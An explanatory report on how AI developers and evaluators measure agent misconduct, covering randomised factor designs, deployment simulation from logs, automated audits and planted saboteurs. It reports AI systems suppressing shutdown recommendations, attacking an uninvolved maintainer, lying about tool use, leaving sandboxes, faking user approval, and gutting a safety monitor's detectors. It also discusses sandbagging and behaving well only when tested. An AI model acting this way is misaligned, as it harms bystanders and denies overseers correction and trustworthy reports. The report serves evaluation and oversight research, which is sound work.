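Evaluators can decide whether a dimension needs its own strata by changing it in a scenario and checking whether the rate of misconduct changes. In a one-factor-at-a-time design, they start from a baseline and change one feature in each comparison. For three features with two settings each (access, approval and tool failure), this takes four contexts, while a full factorial design tests all eight combinations.

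Another AISI study, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), varied 12 factors with between two and eight values each. Changing one factor at a time would require 42 contexts per environment, and testing every combination would require 7.4 million. For each run, the researchers instead chose each factor's value at random, independently of the other factors. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments. In one environment, an assistant sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress a message that recommends shutting the assistant down.

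Testing random combinations of factors is more efficient than changing one factor at a time, because every run gives information about every factor. With 12 two-way factors and 1,300 runs, one-at-a-time testing splits the runs across 13 contexts, so each comparison is between two groups of 100 runs. If each factor is instead on in a random half of the runs, each comparison is between two groups of about 650.

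To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, in which the odds of misconduct are

exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂).

Here b sets the starting level for a model in an environment, and each c depends on the value of one factor. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

Misconduct changed most when the system prompt gave the model a goal, when that goal conflicted with what people at the company wanted, when the prompt warned against actions people would disapprove of, and when it told the model to act independently or to consult someone. In cases where a stated goal or goal conflict had a clear effect, it raised misconduct 92% of the time, as expected. Hints that a person would review the agent's actions had weaker and less consistent effects.

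Some factors affected different developers' models differently. Irrelevant extra material in the environment increased misconduct in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. An evaluator who tested only Google's models would reasonably drop this factor, but it would be a mistake to drop it when testing Anthropic's or Meta's models.

The environment could matter even more. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs of one version of a company email scenario and in none of 1,448 runs of another version. Treating "email assistant" as one stratum would therefore be hard to defend.

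The raw rates don't show how often agents misbehave in real use. The first versions of the environments typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. They also favoured conditions that they expected to make misconduct worse, with goal conflict in 75% of runs and oversight in 25%, and the overall rate of 21% applies to that mix. Some of the misconduct was fairly innocent. In one environment, goal conflict had a large effect on recent Claude models partly because they asked the user for clarification before sending an urgent email, which counted as failing to send it.

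### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on a software project's maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). AISI had given the model internet access and turned off the usual cyber safeguards, so this rate applies to an unusually permissive setup.

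In the October replays, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model just before a key step, with simulated tools so that nothing could reach the real internet. They edited the model's summary of earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet access was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from none of these additions to all 16.

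Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs where the summary contained 16 edits. Yet when asked separately about summaries with about four or more edits, it usually said that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. So asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for running it, at least for this model. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

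The researchers also built 100 varied scenarios to see whether the problem was limited to the original incident. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were the only two of the eight models that never did. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical barriers for not attacking, rather than harm or the limits of its task. Its 0% rate may therefore depend on how difficult the simulated environment made the attack, and could be different in a test with broader access. Claude Opus 5.5 cited harm or the limits of its task more often, but it also suspected more often that it was in an alignment test, which makes its 0% rate harder to interpret.

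### Why one change at a time can miss the problem

GPT-5.5's result suggests an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Here is a simpler invented example, with the share of sessions in which an agent damages a database:

| | Tools work | A tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 0% | 0% |
| Write access | 0.1% | 8% |

The 8% rate appears only when write access and tool failures are combined. An evaluator who starts with read-only access and working tools, then changes one thing at a time, would miss it. They would see 0.1% with write access and 0% with tool failures, and could conclude that write access is slightly risky and tool failures are harmless. Starting from the bottom-right cell would reveal the danger immediately, which is a good reason to use a real incident as a baseline when one is available.

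Even when two factors don't interact in the regression, adding their separate effects can badly underestimate their combined effect. Suppose the baseline failure rate is 0.1% and each factor multiplies the odds of failure by ten. Either factor alone raises the rate to about 1%, so adding the two increases predicts 1.9%, while the regression predicts about 9%.

Real agents also appear to depart from the regression. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues ran some combinations of settings 30 times each to estimate how well the settings could predict behaviour. A regression that added up the settings' effects, with extra factors specific to each environment, captured on average only about half of what was predictable. Interactions between settings may well explain much of the rest. However, the estimates were rough (one exceeded 100%), and in one case the researchers attributed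 the shortfall to a randomly chosen transcript that the regression left out.

A sensible compromise is to test every combination of the few dimensions most likely to interact and pick values for the others at random. Two levels of access, two approval rules, working or failing tools, and three task lengths make 24 combinations, or 7,200 runs at 300 runs each. A third of those runs would be long tasks, which would probably account for most of the cost. A design that only has to include every pair of values would need fewer combinations.

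## Can real conversations serve as a representative test sample?

All of these designs need someone to decide in advance which features of a context matter. A company with a popular product can skip much of that work by taking contexts from its own logs, where they occur in roughly the right proportions, and giving them to the new model. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared its forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

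### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it. What remains is the prefix.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as possible.
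4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
5. Write a grading prompt for each kind of failure, old or new, and freeze it.
6. Grade the new replies. The share that fail is the forecast.
7. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose someone sends four messages about a tax form, and the third is drawn for testing. The new model gets the first three messages and the old model's first two replies, then writes its own third reply. The fourth message must be left out because it responds to the old model's third reply.

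The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. They forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the last of the four models, using prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2.

Real conversations are useful mainly because testers don't have to imagine the users. A larger sample takes more computing time but no extra writing, and models rarely misclassify these conversations as tests.

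### Will a failure become more or less common?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, which gives 27 changes to forecast:

| Size of the real change | Simulation got the direction right | Challenging Prompts got it right |
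|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

For the large changes, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13, a clear improvement on the older test's 7. But three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found zero failures in every model and so predicted no direction. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the older test got 7. The simulation got all three extremism changes right, but luck may have helped, because at around one case per 100,000 replies, each forecast depended on a handful of conversations.

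A developer can't apply the 1.5 threshold before release either, because it refers to the actual change, which is known only after release. For smaller changes, the simulation did little better than chance. It also predicted the wrong direction for one large change. For GPT-5.2, it predicted that sexual content would fall from 56 to 38 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

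### How close were the forecast rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across 60 pairs (20 kinds of failure in each of three releases). The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

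The correlation is weaker evidence for the simulation's accuracy than it seems. Some failures are always common and others always rare, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the true rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

So the simulation has to beat "same rate as the last model" to be worth the trouble. Williams and colleagues preregistered this comparison, which means that they committed to the forecasts and the statistical test before looking at the outcomes. They scored each forecast with

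−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked and K is the number that failed. A forecast gets a high (bad) score if the observed count would be surprising under it.

The simulation failed this test (p = 0.66). It scored better than the old rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. Common failures count most in the score, and a few of them decided the result:

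| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |

The excellent forecast for lying about tools and the poor one for fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the simulation's remaining shortfall against the old rate. The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Using the old rate as the forecast is hard to improve on when little changes, but it can't predict a change, whereas the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple.

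A second preregistered test compared the simulation's rates with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, an older test. The simulation scored better for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found an error in their estimates for the older test, and fixing it improved that test's scores. Before the fix, the simulation had scored better for 8 of 9 kinds (p = 0.006). They also corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, which had favoured the simulation in the first comparison. They disclose all of this and say that the second result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

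The older test was also a fairly weak baseline for estimating real-world failure rates. It measures how often a model fails on hard prompts, so the researchers had to convert that figure into a real-world rate by fitting a line to data from three earlier models for each kind of failure. For non-violent wrongdoing, this gave an estimate of 0.7 cases per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4.

The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses the new forecasts, which the team made after the model's release but before seeing the outcomes.

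### Changed prefixes or an imperfect environment?

Calculator hacking is a failure in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found the problem, so it would have revealed a new failure that nobody was tracking. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the audit can find new failures, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period.

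The forecast for how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation had suggested a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate, and instead the rate tripled.

A forecast can go wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment as well. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its failure rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate on its own prefixes, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

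r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right is the error from changed prefixes, since both runs use the same model and simulated environment. The second is the error from the environment, since the model and the source of the prefixes are the same. The two errors can cancel. If the real rate is 20, and the model's simulated rate is 10 on its own prefixes and 20 on the old ones, the forecast matches the real rate even though each error is a factor of two.

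Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the test environment rather than from changes in what users ask. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test generated replies with different software from the real product, and they have since changed that software. This is encouraging for the method because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users.

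GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were neighbouring versions of one product, so the result doesn't establish that changes in use hardly matter. Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to a model with substantially new abilities or tools. Old logs contain no requests for features that didn't exist when they were recorded.

Even within one deployment, failure rates varied from week to week, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period to get a broad sample, but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better.

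OpenAI also published estimates from production-like conversations when it released GPT-5.5. These would have been a useful second check, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the simulation had changed too much since then for a fair comparison with real rates. Public comparisons of forecasts with outcomes therefore still mainly cover GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases that the researchers analysed in hindsight.

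The company compared simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same kind of prefixes and the same environment so that any flaw affecting both models equally would cancel out. But a flaw in the simulated browser, for example, would still distort the comparison if one model used the browser more than the other. The comparison suggested that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that false claims of finished work would fall by about 30%. The median environment error, measured on GPT-5.5, was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance.

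### Conversations that never enter the sample

A random sample is representative only of the logs it comes from, and those logs leave out many users and conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded people who opt out, business accounts (ChatGPT Enterprise), programmers' access through the API, conversations with attachments, Temporary Chats, Codex and OpenAI's own employees.

Some of these exclusions protect users' privacy, while attachments were excluded because of a technical limitation. The people who opt out or choose a temporary chat probably include many with something sensitive to discuss, and some of the worst failures might occur in those conversations. Excluding Enterprise, API and Codex use removes much of the work in which a model acts for a business or uses tools.

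Checking the forecasts after release doesn't reveal this problem, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the real conversations. Suppose the sample covers 60% of use and has a failure rate of 10 per 100,000, while the rate in the other 40% is five times as high. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 per 100,000. A forecast of 10 would pass the check but understate the overall rate by a factor of 2.6. The check doesn't reveal grader errors either, since a grader that misses half of all lies before release will probably miss about half of them afterwards too.

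OpenAI has tried to cover one of these gaps by simulating its own staff's use of Codex. The simulation pointed to more severe misconduct from GPT-5.6 than from GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. This is a valuable check on an agent, although OpenAI gives no figures for how closely the two results matched, and some of the simulation's prefixes came from early use of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

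OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger run on 54,218 internal tasks. The monitor flagged severe misconduct in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance. But the sample includes only tasks that used at least one tool and whose conversation and files OpenAI could recover. Tasks that depend on outside services are harder to reconstruct, and an agent can do serious damage in them. GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original traffic. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about internal use because its engineers differ from its customers.

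### Where should the conversation be cut?

Drawing user messages at random gives long conversations more weight. In a set of 90 conversations with 2 user messages each and 10 with 40 each, the long ones make up 10% of the conversations but 69% of the messages. If replies fail 0.1% of the time in the short conversations and 0.5% in the long ones, a random draw of messages gives a failure rate of 0.38%. Picking conversations at random and testing only the last reply in each gives 0.14%.

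Both figures are correct. The first estimates how often a reply fails, and the second estimates how often the last reply in a conversation fails. The main GPT-5.4 study sampled messages, whereas the GPT-5.6 card describes sampling conversations and regenerating the final reply, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Last replies may also be unusual, because some people leave when they have what they need and others leave because they are annoyed.

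Wherever the conversation is cut, the new model writes only one reply, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. The simulation can therefore show only how the new model responds to users in conversations that the old model helped to shape. If the new model slowly talks a user into a delusion over twenty messages, the simulation won't show that process. The prefix error for GPT-5.4 was modest, and it includes some of this effect because the model's own prefixes contain its own earlier replies. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so one turn may cover most of a task. The difficulty then is simulating what the tools return.

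Random messages are also an inefficient way to compare two models, because many are greetings or simple requests that any recent model would handle well. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, looked for more informative messages at Meta to help predict which changes to an assistant would make users come back more, as measured by experiments on real users. A language model read each logged conversation and rated every user message by whether the next reply could change the user's progress and whether weaker and stronger assistants would probably differ there. Messages rated at least 3 out of 5 then got a more detailed score, based partly on how much the reply depended on the earlier conversation. The researchers cut each conversation at its highest-scoring message and ranked the conversations by the scores of their five highest-scoring messages.

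They then compared the top of this ranking with random samples from the same pool of 5,000 conversations. The scores are F1, which combines how many of the predicted effects were real with how many of the real effects the test predicted, on a scale up to 100:

| Conversations tested | Most critical | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.3 | 32.4 |
| 250 | 70.2 | 49.5 |
| 500 | 74.7 | 59.5 |
| 1,000 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
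| 2,000 | 79.0 | 72.3 |
| 5,000 | 77.6 | 77.6 |

Selection doubled the score with 100 conversations, but with 5,000 there was nothing left to select. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right conversations, and little from choosing the right message within them. In a separate comparison, cutting at the critical message gave 66.2 and cutting at the last user message gave 65.3. Even that small gap is hard to interpret because the two sets contained different conversations.

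Li and colleagues also had a simulated user continue the conversation for three more turns, which raised the score for the 1,000 most critical conversations from 68.2 to 81.9. Across a broader set of experiments, the gain was 6.6 points, with results ranging from a loss of 6.7 to a gain of 23.7. Williams and colleagues, however, saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns in their preliminary experiments. The results may differ because Li's team was predicting whether people return to an assistant, which depends on the whole conversation, while Williams's team was predicting behavior such as hate speech, which a grader can find in a single reply.

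Li and colleagues point out that whether users return to an assistant is a poor measure of alignment. A flattering assistant might do very well on it. An alignment team could instead ask the judge to look for moments when a dishonest or reckless model would act differently from a good one, but it would have to validate the modified judge separately. The results also wouldn't predict how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the failure rate at hand-picked moments is different. OpenAI also has a tool for this kind of selection, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value conversations for evaluation. Uniform sampling suits a developer who wants to know how often ChatGPT will lie next month, but selected conversations are probably better for deciding between two versions with a budget of 200 tests.

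### Testing without access to the logs

Almost nobody outside an AI company can run a deployment simulation on its logs, because real conversations are private and companies generally can't share them with academics, safety institutes or one another. OpenAI strips identifying details from the conversations before it uses them and publishes only overall rates. Outsiders who want realistic contexts therefore depend on conversations that people agreed to make public.

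Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether the public dataset WildChat could stand in for private logs. They had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use. There were good reasons to expect WildChat to be a poor substitute, because its conversations are two to three years old (April 2023 to May 2024), about two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. People who know their conversations will be public may also leave out sensitive matters.

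WildChat conversations can help predict how a new model will behave in real use. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that estimates of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Testing with WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the WildChat test at about the same rate as in real use, so conversations recorded years before a model existed can reveal a failure peculiar to it.

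Individual forecasts are much less precise than the averages. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. At that precision, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could correspond to a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. This is precise enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to decide whether a model meets a strict limit.

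Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and some of the graders rely on it to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

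WildChat was least accurate on the six kinds of failure most related to agents, including lying about tools or about having finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. That figure can't be on the same scale as the average error of 3.6 times, because those six make up most of the eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in that average, so it is safer to read it as "far worse" than as a multiplier. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are much less common than in Codex, so the gap could be wider for a dedicated coding agent.

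WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, since the people in it were using ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of its prompts, and the resulting ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, a tool that generates test conversations. But they had no real failure rates for the other companies' models to check the ranking against. Each company could check this by running the WildChat comparison on its own models and publishing the size of the errors, without releasing any private conversations. For agents, someone would first have to collect a public set of long, tool-using sessions with the users' consent.

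## How do evaluators search for the contexts where a model behaves worst?

A random sample of real conversations will contain few of the situations in which a model would do something terrible, so in a worst-case search, evaluators build those situations themselves and look for failures. Doing this by hand means inventing a company, writing its emails, building its tools and reading every transcript. Language models can now do most of that work.

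### How an automated audit works

The best-known public tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. It uses three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor runs the test, and the judge scores the result. An audit goes like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed scenario, often just a paragraph, that describes a situation and what to look for.
2. The auditor plans the test, writes the target's system prompt and invents any tools the target needs.
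3. The auditor plays the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so a test payment moves no money.
4. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
5. The judge scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery.
6. Researchers read the worst transcripts and revise the seeds.

One seed in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of the tool, tests whether the target flatters a user in a manic episode. The auditor has to invent that user and keep the conversation going for up to 30 turns by default. When the target refuses, the auditor can rewind instead of rebuilding a long conversation. Rewinding also keeps the failed attempts out of the target's context, where they might have made it suspicious.

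The first release had 111 seeds, which Anthropic ran on 14 models but considered too few to explore many edge cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more in January, including scenarios in which several agents could collude. Anthropic's internal audits are larger. Each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method used on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Even if each scenario fell in a different cell of the 115,200-cell grid described earlier, the full set would cover only about 1% of it.

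The scenarios also cover some contexts less than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company's audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of scenarios with several agents. Most of the testing gives the model a variety of prompts and tools rather than running it in products such as Claude Code.

### Handwritten seeds

Anthropic's researchers first brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They draft rough seeds, drop the redundant or unclear ones, and try the rest on a few models. These sometimes include older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, so they help show whether a seed can produce the behaviour at all. The researchers then read the transcripts and fix whatever the auditor got wrong.

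The researchers choose scenarios they expect to be informative, so the search is limited to what they can imagine. Trying seeds on older models could narrow it further, because a scenario that only a more capable model would exploit might seem uninformative.

Evaluators can use real incidents to find these contexts. While monitoring the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff noticed that some computer-use tasks showed a login screen without providing a password and rewarded the model for guessing one. They built a test with similar screens that had not had this problem in training. All the models they tested tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted something more serious in around 20% of runs.

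Outside evaluators can also find contexts that a developer's staff didn't think of. For example, UK AISI's cybersecurity exercise revealed Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real targets. Anthropic says discoveries by outside evaluators have made it more interested in what its own tests will and won't catch.

### Evolved seeds

A program can also breed seeds. It audits each seed in a starting batch, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and asks a language model to alter them or combine two into one. It then repeats the process with the new batch.

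If the program optimised only the judge's score, it would soon fill the batch with copies of the first idea that worked. To keep the seeds varied, developers can give a seed extra points for being novel or for producing behaviour that few earlier seeds produced. They can also discard near-duplicates and keep a separate archive of unusual seeds, including some with low scores.

The scoring can misdirect the search. If the judge gives a high score to any deception, a seed that orders the target to deceive a regulator will score well. That seed usefully tests whether the target obeys bad instructions, but it doesn't show that the target would deceive anyone without being told to. Seeds evolved against one model may also work less well on the next. There is still little public evidence that evolved seeds find failures that people would miss.

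### Models trained to cause a failure

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained a small model to write the user's messages, using a method called EMBER. In one task, the small model had to get the model being tested to say it had made a mistake after it had answered correctly. One tested model correctly said that Novak Djokovic had won the 2021 Australian Open. After two angry messages, it apologised and named Alexander Zverev instead.

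During training, the small model writes several possible messages for the same point in a conversation. Each message earns a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 if the target fails and 0 if it doesn't. The training then makes each message more or less likely according to

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight messages work, A is about +1.7 for those two and −0.6 for the other six. To train on several turns, the researchers let the conversation continue but adjust the small model only for the words it wrote itself.

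Early versions sent the same message turn after turn, so the researchers added a penalty for repeating phrases. They also had the model write down a strategy before each message, which raised its success rate from about 40% to almost 80% in one experiment.

Tests written for older models can stop working on newer ones. On the task about correct answers, fixed test conversations from a benchmark released in February 2024 triggered failures in four newer models at most 1.4% of the time. The better of two versions of EMBER triggered failures in the same models 21% to 52% of the time. Averaged over all five target models, EMBER's success rates on the three tasks were 45%, 19% and 77%.

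The 19% is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark's fixed conversations averaged 25% on the same task, which required the target to remember a user's preferences. EMBER did better than the fixed conversations only on the two largest of the five targets. All five were fairly small open models, so the results may not carry over to leading models.

EMBER tends to settle on one successful pattern, such as opening with "Wait a minute" and telling the target it is wrong, because it isn't rewarded for finding others. Huang and colleagues got different patterns by training separate copies on different examples, but some of those patterns rarely worked elsewhere.

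The other difficulty is that the formula provides little signal when failures are rare. If one attempt in a thousand produces a failure, a group of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of containing one. In all the other groups, every message gets the same reward, so A doesn't show which was closest to working. Longer conversations make this worse because it is hard to tell which message led to the result. In one experiment, going from one generated turn to three lowered the success rate.

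### What a found failure shows

Anthropic treats individual examples of bad behaviour as informative whatever the average scores are, because one genuine failure proves that a model can fail. Each example also gives evaluators something specific to look for. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The partner then searched older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same.

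A failure in an audit doesn't show how often the model will fail in use, partly because the auditor can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of making the model fail, thirty attempts will produce at least one failure 45% of the time. A reader who sees only the attempt that worked could easily think the model fails on the first attempt.

When evaluators find a context where the model fails, they can estimate the failure rate in that context by running it again many times. They should leave out the run that first revealed the failure, since they chose the context because of it. Suppose 1,000 contexts each have a 0.5% failure rate. If evaluators run each context once, about five will fail, and those five will look more dangerous than the rest even though their failure rate is the same.

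Even a precise failure rate for one context doesn't measure how often that context arises. The audit transcript would look the same whether the situation comes up in one session in a hundred or one in a million.

Average audit scores don't solve this problem because, as Anthropic points out, the absolute scores depend on how many seeds give the target an opportunity to misbehave, and that number is largely arbitrary. Doubling the share of seeds about deception would probably raise every model's deception score. Comparing two models on the same seeds is more reasonable, but a different set of seeds could still change their order.

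Evaluators have to measure how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user.

Some failures also depend on the auditor doing something that a real user might be unable to do. For example, Petri's auditor can write the opening words of the target's reply, a technique called prefilling. If the target then continues with a harmful answer, the evaluator still doesn't know whether it would have started one on its own. *Inspect Petri* turns prefilling off by default because many leading models no longer support it.

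After finding a failure, evaluators can remove parts of the scenario to learn what caused it. Anthropic did this after several models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. The models tried this much less often when the system prompt didn't encourage them to act independently, and somewhat less often when the company's leaders weren't involved. They sometimes reported plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. This suggests that they were partly following a familiar plot, which an evaluator who had read only the first transcripts could have mistaken for moral concern.

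### Why an empty search is hard to interpret

A search may find nothing because the model has no serious fault or because the search was bad at finding one. In *Petri 2.0*, for example, Anthropic tried to make its scenarios more realistic by placing the opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material. Several models then took less drastic action on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggested that some had missed or ignored the opportunity.

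When an audit finds no faults, how much that should reassure an evaluator depends on the audit's sensitivity, the share of real faults it would find. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find 90% of such faults, finding none lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would find only 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%, which hardly justifies the audit.

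The same applies when developers search old records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the search, but a fairly easy one to pass, because the staff already knew what those cases looked like.

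### Testing an audit on known saboteurs

The best way to measure an audit's sensitivity is to run it on models with deliberately planted faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's own audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two benign versions for comparison.

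The audit produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. As its repair, it made the functions that detect deception and self-preservation return empty results, then reported that the service should restart successfully.

A human auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which of five models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two benign models.

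The automated part of the audit caught only one of the three models by itself. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but its overall report on the other two models left it out, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. A few bad transcripts barely change an average. If 20 out of 2,100 transcripts scored 10 instead of 2, the average would rise by less than 0.1. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, which is a good reason not to judge a model by its average score.

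The test was harder than a real audit because even the benign versions misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. But the test was also easier in one way, because the saboteurs also caused damage in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the audit more chances to catch them.

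Three models is also a very small sample. Finding all three faults is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true sensitivity as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Even these figures treat the three saboteurs as a random sample of possible faults, although they all came from the same base model and had similar training.

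### Why this says little about concealed faults

The saboteurs were not trained to hide from an audit. In one transcript, a saboteur correctly refused to release a model without authorisation, but its written reasoning revealed a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. If it had kept that goal out of its reasoning, it would have looked well behaved.

Treutlein and colleagues name other faults that would be harder to catch. A model could do slightly poor work that looks like honest mistakes. No single transcript would prove anything, so the auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks, which the researchers haven't seen their automated auditor do well. A model could also behave properly whenever it suspects a test and sabotage only when it is sure the work is real.

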